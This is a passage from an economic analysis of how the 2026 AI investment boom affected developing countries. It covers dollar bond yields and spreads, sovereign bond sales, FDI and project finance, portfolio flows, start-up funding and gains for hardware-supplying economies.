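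### Developing countries' dollar yields

On 13 October 2026 strategists at Bank of America said that AI companies' borrowing was raising costs for developing countries. Bloomberg published the story, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *ИИ-бум вытесняет развивающиеся страны с рынков капитала* (2026). Other outlets then repeated it with varying accuracy, and Век made two of the dollar figures ten times too large. 金融界 gives these:

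- The average yield on emerging markets' dollar bonds had risen by almost one percentage point since the middle of the year, to its highest since April 2025.
- Governments in emerging markets had sold $45 billion of international bonds since 1 July, against $91 billion in the same period of 2025.
- Investment-grade governments accounted for $29 billion of this, 56% less than a year earlier.
- Amazon and Alphabet had sold about $70 billion of bonds since the middle of the year.

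The strategists also named war, expensive oil and rising policy rates as causes. Their figures show that yields rose while technology companies were borrowing, but cannot separate AI's effect from those of the other causes.

Most of the increase in emerging markets' yields came from the Treasury yield, which rose 0.8 points, from about 4.5% in early summer to just over 5.3% in the week of the Bank of America story. If emerging markets' yields rose by almost one point over the same months, their average spread over Treasuries widened by no more than about 0.2 points.

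Spreads narrowed over a longer period. The World Bank's *Why have rising sovereign bond yields in advanced economies not hit developing economies harder?* (2026) found that the median yield on developing countries' dollar bonds rose by less than the ten-year Treasury yield between 27 February, just before the war, and 18 September. In mid-September the median yield was about 9% for countries with weak credit and 6.3% for those with stronger credit. Vamvakidis and Wu also found in October that spreads over advanced economies remained fairly compressed.

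The benchmark yield on dollar debt had risen, but the extra yield that investors charge for a borrower's risk had not. Investors did not think that Kenya or Indonesia had become more likely to default, yet both countries had to pay the higher total. *Advanced-economy bond yields are lifting borrowing costs for developing countries* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned of this after a meeting of G20 finance ministers.

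The AI boom could have raised developing countries' borrowing costs even though spreads are narrow. If investors sell Treasuries and Mexican bonds equally to buy Amazon's, both yields rise and the spread between them stays the same. The spread also shrinks when investors become more worried about the US government, even if they feel no better about Mexico. And optimism about AI may itself have made investors more willing to take risks, in which case the boom would have raised the base rate and lowered the spread together.

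Narrow spreads do rule out a general flight of capital from developing countries. The World Bank's economists found that currencies and portfolio flows weakened early in the war and then steadied. By contrast, crises followed some earlier rises in American interest rates.

### Why governments sold fewer bonds

The fall in bond sales from $91 billion to $45 billion looks more alarming than the change in yields, and it was uneven. Investment-grade governments' sales fell 56% to $29 billion, which implies they sold about $66 billion a year earlier. That leaves a fall from about $25 billion to $16 billion for the other governments.

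| Sovereign bond sales since 1 July ($bn) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 66 | 29 | −56% |
| Below investment grade | 25 | 16 | −36% |
| Total | 91 | 45 | −51% |

Investment-grade governments account for four-fifths of the fall. Competition from hyperscalers should hurt these governments most, because the insurers and pension funds that buy Alphabet's bonds can also buy Mexico's. The $46 billion shortfall is also of the same order as the $70 billion that Amazon and Alphabet raised.

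The shortfall may instead have arisen because many governments had already borrowed what they needed. Martinez (2026) reports in *Emerging Nations Borrow a Record $450 Billion, Brazil Among Them* that emerging economies sold a record $450 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026. That total probably covers more borrowers than Bank of America's count, but if borrowers had brought only a tenth of it forward from the autumn, that would explain the whole shortfall. Governments had good reason to borrow early once a war had started and yields were climbing.

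The governments that could borrow early or wait were mostly the stronger ones. A country with an investment-grade rating, decent reserves and domestic buyers for its bonds can put off borrowing when it is expensive, while a country with a weak rating and a bond falling due may have to pay whatever investors ask. That would produce a larger fall in borrowing among investment-grade countries even if Amazon had no effect.

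The IMF noted in October 2025 that many emerging-market governments with strong finances were also turning to local-currency bonds and finding new buyers at home. Those with weaker policies and little domestic saving still depended on borrowing in foreign currency.

The evidence that lenders became less willing to lend is weaker here than higher yields and lower bond sales would usually suggest. The premium they charged for default risk barely changed, and the rise in the Treasury yield would by itself persuade a finance minister to delay borrowing. So the boom may have reduced borrowing somewhat by raising the Treasury yield, but there is no sign in the figures that investors were refusing to lend to governments.

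### Yields at home

Many governments borrow mostly in their own currency, and in several African countries yields on those bonds were low or falling while American, Japanese and British yields rose. The Lowy Institute's *Debt costs are surging in the West* gives these figures for September 2026:

| Country | Ten-year yield in local currency | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 15.8% | Lowest since 2012 |
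| Uganda | 15.1% | Near the bottom of its range over the past year |
| Kenya | 12.5% | Touched a 13-year low earlier in 2026 |
| South Africa | 9% | Near 12% in mid-2024 |

Local causes explain much of this. Zambia had been restructuring its debts, and South Africa's central bank had won investors' trust on inflation. These yields might have been lower still without the rise in US yields.

Foreign investors also helped emerging-market bonds hold up during the worldwide sell-off, according to a September column on Advisor Perspectives. The carry trade, funded by cheap borrowing in currencies such as the yen, had returned about 22% since the end of 2024. The column cited two other reasons. Chinese households held about $25.6 trillion in bank deposits, enough that the country's AI companies were not crowding out other borrowers, and investors' worries about public debt were centred on France,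 Japan and the United States.

Carry trades can reverse quickly because investors make them with borrowed money. A country that relies on them pays less to borrow now but is more exposed if AI shares crash.

### War, oil and deficits

The war in the Middle East, which began at the end of February, pushed oil above $100 a barrel by September. Central banks turned to tighter policy as inflation picked up, and governments were running large deficits. Each of these would have raised yields even without the AI investment boom.

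The causes should leave different traces, although some of them are hard to tell apart:

| Cause | Expected short-term rates | Term premium | Developing countries' spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, oil and inflation | Higher | Somewhat higher | Wider, especially for oil importers |
| Deficits in rich countries | Little change | Higher | Narrower or unchanged |
| Heavy AI bond sales | Little change | Higher | Unchanged, or wider for investment-grade countries |
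| Hopes of faster growth from AI | Higher | Little change | Narrower |

No single cause explains why expected short-term rates and the term premium both rose in 2026 while spreads narrowed. War and inflation are the obvious explanation for the rise in expected short-term rates. In April the IMF observed that investors in some economies had switched from expecting rate cuts to expecting increases. But an oil shock should have widened spreads, so their narrowing suggests another cause, such as worries about rich countries' debts or a strong appetite for risk.

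Inflation also doesn't explain the rise in real yields. The return on 30-year US bonds after inflation was around 3% in August, close to its highest in 18 years, according to Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months*. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, found real yields at their highest in more than a decade across the major economies and linked them to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Tighter monetary policy also raises real yields, so their rise only slightly narrows the possible causes.

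Deficits and AI bonds look the same in the first two columns of the table. Both add long-term debt to the market and raise the term premium. Treasury yields alone aren't enough to tell their effects apart, which is why Brooks and Yardeni's firm disagree on much of this.

The timing does not settle what raised Treasury yields either. AI companies sold bonds heavily from the start of the year, yet the Treasury yield rose by only about 0.2 percentage points between the early months and early summer. That small rise is evidence against blaming bond sales, and equally against blaming the war, which began in that period. Most of the increase came between early summer and October, when investors had time to conclude that the war, the deficits and the AI borrowing would all continue.

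### What it would cost Kenya

Kenya sold a $1.5 billion bond in 2024 that it has to repay or refinance by 2031. If it replaced the whole amount now with a new seven-year bond, each percentage point of yield would cost it $15 million a year.

| Part of the yield | Points | Cost a year ($m) | Cost over seven years ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the Treasury yield in 2026 | 1.0 | 15 | 105 |
| AI's share, if a fifth | 0.2 | 3 | 21 |
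| AI's share, if a third | 0.33 | 5 | 35 |
| Spread over Treasuries | 4 | 60 | 420 |

The four-point spread is the World Bank's median yield of 9% for countries with weak credit minus a Treasury yield of 5%. Kenya's own spread may differ. On these figures, the AI boom would cost Kenya's budget $3 million to $5 million a year, compared with $60 million for the extra yield lenders charge because of Kenya's credit risk.

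At 9%, the new bond would save Kenya about $20 million a year compared with the old one, sold at 10.375% in February 2024. The rate would be lower despite the jump in Treasury yields because Kenya's spread would be smaller than the roughly six points it paid then. A government replacing a bond from the years of low rates would pay more. For example, replacing $1.5 billion at 6.875%, the coupon on the bond that Kenya finished paying off in 2024, with debt at 9% would cost an extra $32 million a year.

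Public borrowers in developing countries as a group sold $251 billion of bonds in 2025. If AI added 0.2 to 0.33 percentage points to the yield on a similar amount in 2026, they would pay $500 million to $830 million more in interest every year until those bonds mature. Each further year of similar borrowing at the higher rate would add the same amount again to the annual interest bill. Other shocks are bigger. For example, an economy that imports 40 million barrels of oil a year pays $40 million more for every $1 rise in the price of a barrel.

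Small increases in borrowing costs still hurt governments with little room in their budgets. The median developing country spends about 9.5% of its public revenue on interest, according to a UN Development Programme report that Век cites. This is the highest share in 25 years and more than three times that of high-income countries. Countries with a lot of short-term debt are exposed sooner. Their median dollar yield was about 7% in September, compared with 6.1% for countries with less.

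Merveille Paja, who covers sovereign credit at Bank of America, warned that higher yields could make it hard for governments to refinance maturing debt, Sina Finance reported. The danger for a frontier market is that investors refuse to lend at all for a few months. If that happened to Kenya, it would have to take $1.5 billion from its reserves or its budget, which would do far more harm than $5 million a year in interest.

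### A test for developing countries

AMRO's method could show whether hyperscalers' bond sales raise developing countries' yields directly. Lu and Xia applied it to Treasuries and then discussed what the result might mean for Asia. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the yields of developing countries themselves. It would go roughly like this:

1. List every large bond sale by a technology company, with its size and the hour of the announcement. Estimate how much of it came as a surprise by comparing it with analysts' forecasts.
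2. Drop the days with major economic data, oil shocks or news of the war.
3. Measure the change in the dollar yields of perhaps 30 developing countries over the next two days, and split it into the Treasury yield and the spread.
4. Compare countries and maturities. If hyperscalers compete directly for the same lenders, yields on long bonds from investment-grade countries such as Mexico and Indonesia should rise more than yields on Kenya's.
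5. Follow the yields for several weeks to see whether the increase lasts.

Step 4 matters most because the US government deficit would not obviously explain why Mexico's 30-year bonds do worse than its five-year bonds specifically on days when Meta borrows.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect is the normal daily movement in yields. If a yield normally moves by about six basis points a day, the average over 14 deals has a standard error of 6 / √14, or 1.6 basis points, so a researcher can reliably detect only effects of more than about 3 basis points. AMRO's estimate of 3.8 is just above that threshold. Detecting an effect of one basis point on a country's spread would take about 150 deals. Comparing two bonds on the same day would take fewer, because most news about war, oil and interest rates affects both bonds and cancels out.

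## Has the AI boom reduced foreign investment in developing countries?

Foreign companies invested slightly more in developing countries in 2025 than in 2024, and more again in the first half of 2026. Foreign investors bought large amounts of emerging-market bonds in 2026 but sold shares heavily, mainly in South Korea and Taiwan. Some kinds of investment fell sharply, including new factories, renewable energy projects and funding for start-ups. In most of these cases, trade policy, interest rates or local conditions explain the fall better than AI does.

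### Direct investment

UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) estimates that foreign direct investment in developing economies rose 2% in 2025, to $901 billion. In January, UNCTAD's *Global Investment Trends Monitor* (2026) had estimated a 2% fall, so a change this small may not mean much. UNCTAD also counts Singapore and Hong Kong as developing economies, although the IMF classes them as advanced and a lot of money passes through them on its way elsewhere.

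| FDI inflows ($bn) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1,532 | 1,624 |
| United States | 284 | 277 |
| Developing economies, UNCTAD's group | 883 | 901 |
| The same without Singapore and Hong Kong | 609 | 634 |
| China | 116 | 105 |
| India | 27 | 39 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 165 | 188 |
| Africa | 94 | 70 |
| Least developed countries | 36 | 43 |

Foreign direct investment in the United States fell slightly in 2025. It should have risen if the AI boom were pulling such investment away from developing countries. Inflows to rich countries as a whole rose by 11%, but the increase was in Europe, where transfers through financial centres such as Switzerland distort the totals. Inflows to developing economies were 23% above their average for the previous 15 years, while those to rich countries were 13% below theirs.

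Two large falls in foreign investment have local explanations. China's inflows fell from more than $160 billion in 2023 to $105 billion in 2025, which UNCTAD attributes mostly to rising wages, companies moving factories to South-East Asia, and political tensions, including restrictions on technology. Africa's total fell by $24 billion because the 2024 figure included a very large property deal in Egypt. Without that deal, Egypt's inflows would have risen by about a quarter.

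In the first half of 2026, FDI rose by 37% worldwide but only 8% in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *Developing Economies See 8% FDI Rise as Project Announcements Fall* (2026). The gap could mean that rich countries drew money away from poorer ones, but it could also reflect the volatility of inflows to rich countries, which swing a lot from year to year because they include takeovers and transfers between branches of the same company.

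Announcements of new projects fell in the same months. This is more worrying because announcements are an early sign of what companies will build. CNN الاقتصادية's *الاستثمار الأجنبي يقفز 37% عالمياً.. لكن المشروعات الجديدة تتراجع* (2026) links companies' caution to geopolitical tensions, energy costs and disrupted supply chains.

### Data centres and other projects

UNCTAD tracks announcements of two kinds of new project. Greenfield projects are mostly in industry. International project finance mostly pays for infrastructure, with several investors funding one large project and borrowing much of the money. Investors may spend the announced amounts over many years or not at all.

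| Change in announced value worldwide, 2024–25 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Data centres | +235 |
| Oil and gas | +38 |
| Semiconductors | +13 |
| Real estate | −31 |
| Renewable energy | −37 |
| Other infrastructure | −55 |
| Other manufacturing with international supply chains | −55 |

The combined value of the two kinds of project rose by only about $43 billion, to $2,575 billion, so the value of everything except data centres fell by about $190 billion. UNCTAD says the value of data-centre projects grew by more than 80%, which implies they were worth up to about $530 billion in 2025, or roughly a fifth of all announced investment.

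UNCTAD raises the concern that data centres may be crowding out investment in other infrastructure. Infrastructure funds, insurers and private lenders can finance either, and data centres offer strong demand and fairly predictable income. A wind farm in Kenya might therefore struggle to attract lenders that would have backed it five years ago.

The figures for developing countries only partly fit this. They cover the industries that UNCTAD considers most relevant to the UN's development goals, and the table combines greenfield projects with project finance.

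| Announced in developing economies ($bn) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and information services, including data centres | 84 | 103 | 199 |
| Renewable energy | 407 | 295 | 279 |
| Other power | 70 | 46 | 34 |
| Transport (project finance only) | 94 | 27 | 48 |
| Food and agriculture | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Water and sanitation | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| All these industries, plus health and education | 705 | 516 | 619 |
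| All except telecoms and information services | 621 | 413 | 419 |

Investment outside telecoms fell by a third in 2024, when digital investment grew by only $19 billion. In 2025 digital investment nearly doubled and other investment stopped falling. If data centres were taking money from power stations and railways in the same countries, the largest fall should have come in 2025. The decline in renewable energy investment is also weak evidence of crowding out by AI, because international investment in renewables has fallen worldwide for four years in a row, starting before most of the data-centre boom.

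The AI boom's estimated effect on interest rates is too small to explain these falls. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for a solar plant and repays it in equal instalments over 25 years. At 8% interest, it pays $9.37 million a year. If the AI boom raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points, it pays $9.53 million, 1.7% more. Few developers would abandon a plant over that increase, though those already struggling might.

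However, fewer projects are finding lenders, which is the best evidence for crowding out. The number of project finance deals in the table's industries fell from 785 to 627 in 2025, although telecoms deals rose from 48 to 58. The value of the non-telecoms deals rose by about 15%, so the average deal became much larger. Lenders may have less time and money for small projects when large ones are available. But UNCTAD also mentions high financing costs, currency risk and difficulty getting long-term contracts to sell electricity, all of which a small solar developer in a heavily indebted country would face even without an AI boom.

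### A few big hosts

Announced digital greenfield investment in developing economies rose by $58 billion in 2025, to $123 billion. Two projects account for nearly all of the increase. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced a $40.6 billion data centre in Brazil, and Alphabet announced $14.5 billion of investment in India.

The ByteDance project also masks how weak investment was in the rest of Latin America. Announced greenfield investment in the region fell from about $170 billion in 2024 to less than $120 billion, and would have been under $80 billion without ByteDance. In Argentina it fell from about $37 billion to $1.4 billion. Regional totals can therefore make it look as if data centres have replaced other investment even in countries that have hardly any data centres.

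As a group, developing economies have kept just over a third of the world's digital greenfield investment since 2000. Most of their share goes to Asia, and African countries get very little. The least developed countries attracted $1.2 billion of telecoms and information projects in 2025, about a twelfth of what Alphabet plans to spend in India.

### Factories

The value of the manufacturing projects that foreign companies announced in developing Asia fell by 28% in 2025. In India it fell from about $65 billion to $27 billion, apparently more because projects were smaller than because there were fewer of them. In the South-East Asian industries most dependent on international supply chains, it fell from $31 billion to $14 billion.

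Tariffs look like the main cause. UNCTAD found that companies were postponing or shrinking projects because they did not know what duties their exports would face. Worldwide, the number of new textile, clothing and leather projects fell by 35%, while the number of machinery projects fell by 6% and their value rose slightly. Clothing factories are fairly cheap to build, so a higher cost of capital should have hurt them less than makers of heavy equipment, whereas a tariff would hurt them more because many exist to export.

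Mexico's announced greenfield investment fell from $44 billion to $24 billion, although companies had seen the country as a convenient place to make goods for the United States. Firms were uncertain about the future of the North American trade agreement. Mexico's actual FDI inflows rose, mostly because foreign companies already there reinvested their profits.

AI may have played a larger part in chip-making. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced a $100 billion investment in the United States in 2025, the largest greenfield project in any rich country that year. Demand for AI chips makes such a plan affordable. But American tariffs and subsidies help explain why TSMC chose Arizona over Malaysia, so the effects of the AI boom and trade policy are hard to separate.

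American companies were already focusing more on their home market before the data-centre boom. Among the largest, the share of assets held abroad fell from 43% in 2017–19 to 39% in 2022–24. The share fell less at technology companies than at drug makers and oil companies, and technology companies' foreign assets grew by more than 20% in 2025.

### Bonds in, shares out

In April 2026 the IMF described capital flows to emerging markets as "K-shaped" because bond investment was rising while foreign direct investment and investment in shares were falling (*Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East*, 2026).

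UNCTAD's rising FDI totals do not necessarily contradict the IMF's chart, which shows net flows, after subtracting what emerging markets invest abroad. China received $105 billion of FDI in 2025 but invested $174 billion in other countries. A country's net flows can therefore fall because its own companies are expanding overseas, even if foreigners invest as much as before.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of banks and other financial firms, estimates that portfolio investors took money out of emerging markets in March, when the war in the Middle East was escalating, and put some back in April. Outflows resumed in the following months, although bonds still attracted money in June.

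| Foreign portfolio flows to emerging markets, 2026 ($bn) | Shares | Bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | −46.1 | +28.3 | −17.8 |
| September | −19.2 | −7.0 | −26.3 |
| October | −31.7 | −2.1 | −33.8 |
| January–September | −113.9 | +246 | +132 |

The cumulative figures come from 财联社's *新兴市场，9月遭遇外资“大撤离”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IIF's data. Foreigners' net sales of emerging-market shares were about four times as large as in the same months of 2025. But their bond purchases were more than twice as large as their share sales, so emerging markets still gained portfolio money. Including October, the gain for the year is about $98 billion.

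Foreigners bought $246 billion of developing countries' bonds in nine months when technology companies were borrowing record amounts. Competition from Amazon and Meta should have been most obvious in the bond market, so this is strong evidence against a general withdrawal of lenders. It is weaker evidence that the AI boom did no harm, because total purchases can stay high if hedge funds buy more short-term debt while insurers buy fewer 30-year bonds. The IMF observed that investors favoured short-term debt and carry trades, which suggests that some of this may have happened.

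The bond outflow in September followed the Federal Reserve's first rate rise since 2023. Reuters' *Hawkish Fed triggers emerging market outflows in September* (2026) reports that the pressure built in the second half of the month, and that investors withdrew money from funds holding emerging markets' dollar bonds in the week of the decision. AI spending may have added to the inflation that worried the Fed, but so had the war and expensive oil. The war was also the obvious cause of the outflow in March.

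### Why foreigners sold Asian shares

Most of the selling was in South Korea and Taiwan, which the IIF counts as emerging markets and the IMF counts as advanced economies. In June foreigners withdrew $30.5 billion from South Korean shares, the most in over 25 years, and $18.3 billion from Taiwanese shares, according to *上月新興市場股票淨流出461億美元*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. They also withdrew $14 billion from Chinese shares. The total outflow from emerging-market shares was $46.1 billion, less than the $62.8 billion withdrawn from these three markets, so the other markets together must have gained about $17 billion.

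The IIF's figures thus give little support to the idea that investors sold shares in poorer countries to pay for American data centres. South Korea and Taiwan make the chips for those data centres, and their share prices had risen sharply because of the AI boom. Before September's heavy selling, South Korea's main index had already risen by 62% that year.

A large rise in share prices can lead funds to sell even if their view of a market hasn't changed. After a 62% rise in South Korean shares, a fund that keeps 10% of its money there has to sell about a third of those shares to return to 10%, if its other holdings haven't moved. The fund can put the proceeds into Brazil or Alphabet, so its sales don't show where the money went.

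By October investors had become doubtful about AI itself. Xinhua's *Foreign investors sell S. Korean stocks for 2nd month in October* (2026) reports the South Korean regulator's figure of $19.5 billion in net foreign sales that month and links the sales to worries that AI investment could not last. The IIF estimated $14.6 billion for the same month, according to 新浪财经 (2026). Even the regulator's higher figure was only about 1.4% of the South Korean shares that foreigners still held, and foreigners bought South Korean bonds that month.

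Foreign investors pulled money out of other Asian markets too. EconoTimes' *Taiwan, South Korea Lead October's $49.77 Billion Asian Equity Outflow* (2026) reports that they withdrew almost $50 billion from seven markets in October, and cites doubts about the returns on AI investment and limits on building data centres as reasons. Investors therefore left because the boom seemed to be weakening, not because it was drawing their money elsewhere.

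Emerging-market bonds held up while AI shares fell, according to 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 신흥국 채권 '뜻밖의 안전자산' EMB 3Q 최대 유입*, which calls them an unexpected safe haven. A sharper fall in AI shares might do more harm, since the IMF found that debt flows react much more strongly once investors are frightened.

The IIF's chief economist, Jonathan Fortun, attributed the selling in June to higher interest rates around the world, uncertainty about China, weaker confidence in company profits, and the sensitivity of technology and energy holdings. Only some of these reasons involve AI. Fortun wrote that investors were still willing to lend to emerging markets but were less keen to hold more of their shares.

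### Start-ups

By one estimate, AI companies receive 61% of the world's venture capital, which is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. The large American funds invest both at home and in developing countries, and the dollars they put into an American AI company cannot also go to a payments company in Lagos. So start-ups may be more directly exposed to the AI boom than other borrowers and issuers in developing countries.

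But a rising share does not prove that others have lost funding. Suppose AI companies raise $30 and other start-ups raise $70. If AI companies then raise $110 and the others still raise $70, AI's share rises from 30% to 61%.

Start-ups in developing countries lost a great deal of investment, but most of the loss came early. Industry counts are approximate and differ in what they include.

| Venture funding ($bn) | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
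|---|---|---|---|
| India | 38 | 10 | 14 |
| Latin America | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Africa | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate from almost zero to more than 5% between March 2022 and July 2023. Investors had been paying high prices for companies that might make a profit in ten years, and higher interest rates made those distant profits worth less. The AI boom can't explain most of the collapse, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022 and the largest investments in AI companies came in 2025 and 2026.

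AI better explains the weak recovery in Latin America and Africa. Funds had money to invest again, and many chose AI companies, most of which are in the United States. But investors had also struggled to sell earlier stakes in these regions, and falling currencies had cut the dollar value of African companies' revenue. India recovered somewhat despite having few large AI companies, which suggests local prospects still matter.

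### Gulf, Japanese and Korean money

UNCTAD reports that foreign companies have promised to invest about $1 trillion in the United States. About half of that is Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centres. Its backers are the American companies OpenAI and Oracle, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and MGX, an AI investment company backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. Because two of the backers are American, the foreign partners' share must be less than the full $500 billion.

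In 2025, Japan and South Korea also promised to invest $550 billion and $350 billion in the United States in return for lower American tariffs. These pledges cover shipyards and energy as well as chips, so trade policy explains them at least as well as AI does.

Very little of the promised $1 trillion seems to have arrived in 2025, since total FDI in the United States fell by $7 billion. UNCTAD expects companies to carry out their plans over five to ten years. If they kept every promise, they would invest $100 billion to $200 billion a year, a large amount compared with the $277 billion of FDI that the United States received in 2025. The effect on other countries may therefore come later.

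| FDI outflows ($bn) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 204 | 186 |
| United Arab Emirates | 77 | 63 |
| South Korea | 50 | 41 |
| Kuwait | 10 | 36 |

The four countries together invested $326 billion abroad in 2025, down from $341 billion in 2024. These totals don't show how much went to developing countries. Project announcements give a better idea for the UAE and the rest of developing Asia, but not for Japan or South Korea, which UNCTAD counts as developed.

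Companies from developing Asia announced $481 billion of greenfield projects abroad in 2025, up from $357 billion. Projects within the region rose only from $148 billion to $151 billion, so almost all of the increase was elsewhere. TSMC's American factories and a $43 billion AI campus that MGX plans in France together exceed the increase. The additional investment therefore went to rich countries, but Asian companies did not cut the total they planned to invest in their own region.

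Africa has more to lose if Gulf investors decide to invest elsewhere. Companies from the UAE have announced about $260 billion of greenfield projects in Africa since 2010, much of it since 2021. That is more than Chinese companies have announced. UAE companies were still announcing large projects in 2025, including a $4 billion oil and gas project in Uganda.

The war is a bigger threat to these projects than AI. UNCTAD expects Gulf investors to concentrate on needs at home, and they have already delayed or cancelled some takeovers. If their investment in Africa falls in 2026, attributing the fall to Stargate would require checking whether they kept paying for American data centres. If they cut back on both, the war is the more likely cause.

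### Is capital scarce at all?

World Bank president Ajay Banga said in October 2026 that the availability of capital was "not really an issue", and much of the evidence supports this. Foreigners bought $246 billion of emerging-market bonds in nine months, FDI in developing economies was rising, and large projects in Brazil and India found backers. There may instead be a shortage of projects that investors trust to make money. For example, water companies that can't charge enough to cover their costs would find it hard to borrow even without competition from Meta's bonds.

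The poorest countries also have little foreign investment to lose. FDI provides less than a quarter of the external finance of the least developed countries, and portfolio investment is negligible. Aid provides 39% and money sent home by migrants 35%. A cut in aid budgets would hurt these countries more than any plausible shift in bond investors' preferences.

However, total flows don't measure borrowing costs, and small projects can struggle to raise money while large ones raise it easily, as the drop in the number of project finance deals suggests. A government that can borrow at 9% may not be able to afford to build a hospital at that rate.

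Rising totals also don't show how much would have been invested without the boom. In the two-region model, every $100 of additional data centres reduced investment in developing countries by about $24. At that rate, this year's increase in spending by the nine largest companies would reduce it by about $120 billion, or roughly 1% of everything developing countries invest. Most of that investment is domestic, so much of the loss wouldn't appear in figures for foreign investment. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed, since a single property deal in Egypt can change Africa's FDI by a quarter.

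## Which developing economies gain from the buildout, and what would a slump cost them?

Much of what technology companies spend on data centres becomes income in the countries that make the chips, memory, servers and power equipment. A few of these countries are developing economies, and those few have probably gained more from the orders than they have lost through higher interest rates. Most developing countries sell the AI industry little or nothing.

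### Who makes the hardware

The biggest suppliers are advanced economies, above all Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

Several developing countries also supply hardware. In October, the IMF raised its growth forecasts for suppliers including Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, as well as South Korea (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Malaysia does 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly and testing, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private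 companies. Vietnam is trying to move into chip design. India has taken part in the boom more as a site for data centres.

Export figures overstate what these countries earn. A Malaysian factory that imports $70 of chips, packages and tests them, and sells them for $100 adds $100 to exports but only $30 to GDP. A company in Taiwan that makes the chips itself keeps much more of the price.

The suppliers also depend heavily on the United States and China, which account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If American companies stopped ordering, Thai and Malaysian factories would struggle to find other buyers.

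Data centres also need metals, especially copper. If a 900-megawatt campus uses 25 tonnes of copper per megawatt and copper costs $12,000 a tonne, the campus's copper would cost $270 million, while its computing equipment would cost many billions. Miners in Chile or Zambia would share the $270 million with smelters and cable makers. But if the extra demand raises the price of copper, Zambia earns more on every tonne it exports, including the copper that goes into cars and houses. That could be worth more to Zambia than the data-centre orders.

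### How the payment comes back as a loan

Hardware imports create some of the capital inflow recorded in the United States. If American companies buy $100 billion more servers from Taiwan and South Korea, and nothing else in the American economy changes, the US current account worsens by $100 billion and foreigners gain $100 billion in claims on the United States. If the server makers leave their dollars in an American bank, buy Treasuries or build a factory in Arizona, the US accounts record a capital inflow, though nobody had to sell Brazilian bonds or other emerging-market assets to fund it.

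The makers and their workers will spend some of the money. How much other countries have to lend depends on how much of the income the makers' countries save:

| Share saved by the makers' countries | Lent abroad by them ($bn) | Lent by other countries ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |

The table assumes that the makers' countries spend the rest on imports, which also raises other countries' income. A Malaysian company that sells parts to a Taiwanese server maker can save some of its new earnings, so even in the last column, some of the money would not otherwise have gone to Brazil or Kenya.

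The nine companies that TrendForce covers are spending about $490 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. As a rough estimate, if 65% of the increase goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, and half the value of that equipment comes from foreign factories, the companies import about $160 billion more. If the exporting countries saved 60% of this, they would finance about $95 billion, or a fifth of the increase in spending.

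The true share could well be smaller, because chip makers are also building factories, and a Korean company that puts its profits into a new plant at home has less to lend to Americans. But a country whose exports grow by 80% in a year can hardly spend all the extra income at once, so its surplus probably widens at first.

This also limits how much capital a slump would free up for poorer countries. If American companies cancelled the $100 billion of servers, they would need $100 billion less capital, but in the 60% case the countries that make the servers would also save $60 billion less. Other borrowers would have only $40 billion more to draw on.

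### A divided world economy

The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies account for 95% of this growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April figures, and that the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies.

The IMF traces the divide to two shocks, expensive energy and demand for AI hardware. Countries with little exposure to the energy shock and close ties to hardware supply are doing best. Energy importers with little connection to the technology, including many low-income countries, are doing worst, with higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. South Korea and Thailand import most of their fuel, but their hardware sales help pay for it.

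| Growth (%) | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Advanced economies | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Developing countries | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| China | 5.0 | 4.5 | – |
| India | 7.7 | 7.0 | – |

The war explains much of the slowdown in these figures more directly than the AI boom does. The IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10% this year and Saudi Arabia's by 3.3%, and it counts all five as developing countries. The forecast rebound in 2027 depends on the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, reopening in March. India, which sells little AI hardware, is growing faster than any other large economy.

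The count of 32 economies probably exaggerates the divide as well. When some countries shrink, the growing ones account for more than 100% of the net increase in world output. If they account for 110%, the largest of them can reach the 95% mark with only 86% of the growing countries' combined growth (95 / 110), so fewer countries are needed.

### Where developing countries get data centres

Companies have built almost 3,000 data centres in developing countries since 2000, more than half of them in the past few years, according to Aykut and colleagues. Annual investment rose from $6 billion in 2015 to $31 billion in 2024, then fell to $23 billion in 2025. These totals cover China, where some of the world's biggest spenders are based, so they look too low to include most of the computing equipment.

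Most of the new sites are in Asia, particularly China, Malaysia and Indonesia. Brazil and Mexico lead in Latin America. Chinese companies and state-owned telecoms operators pay for most of China's data centres themselves, so foreign investment plays a small part there. The study's data on foreign investment show how little has gone to other regions:

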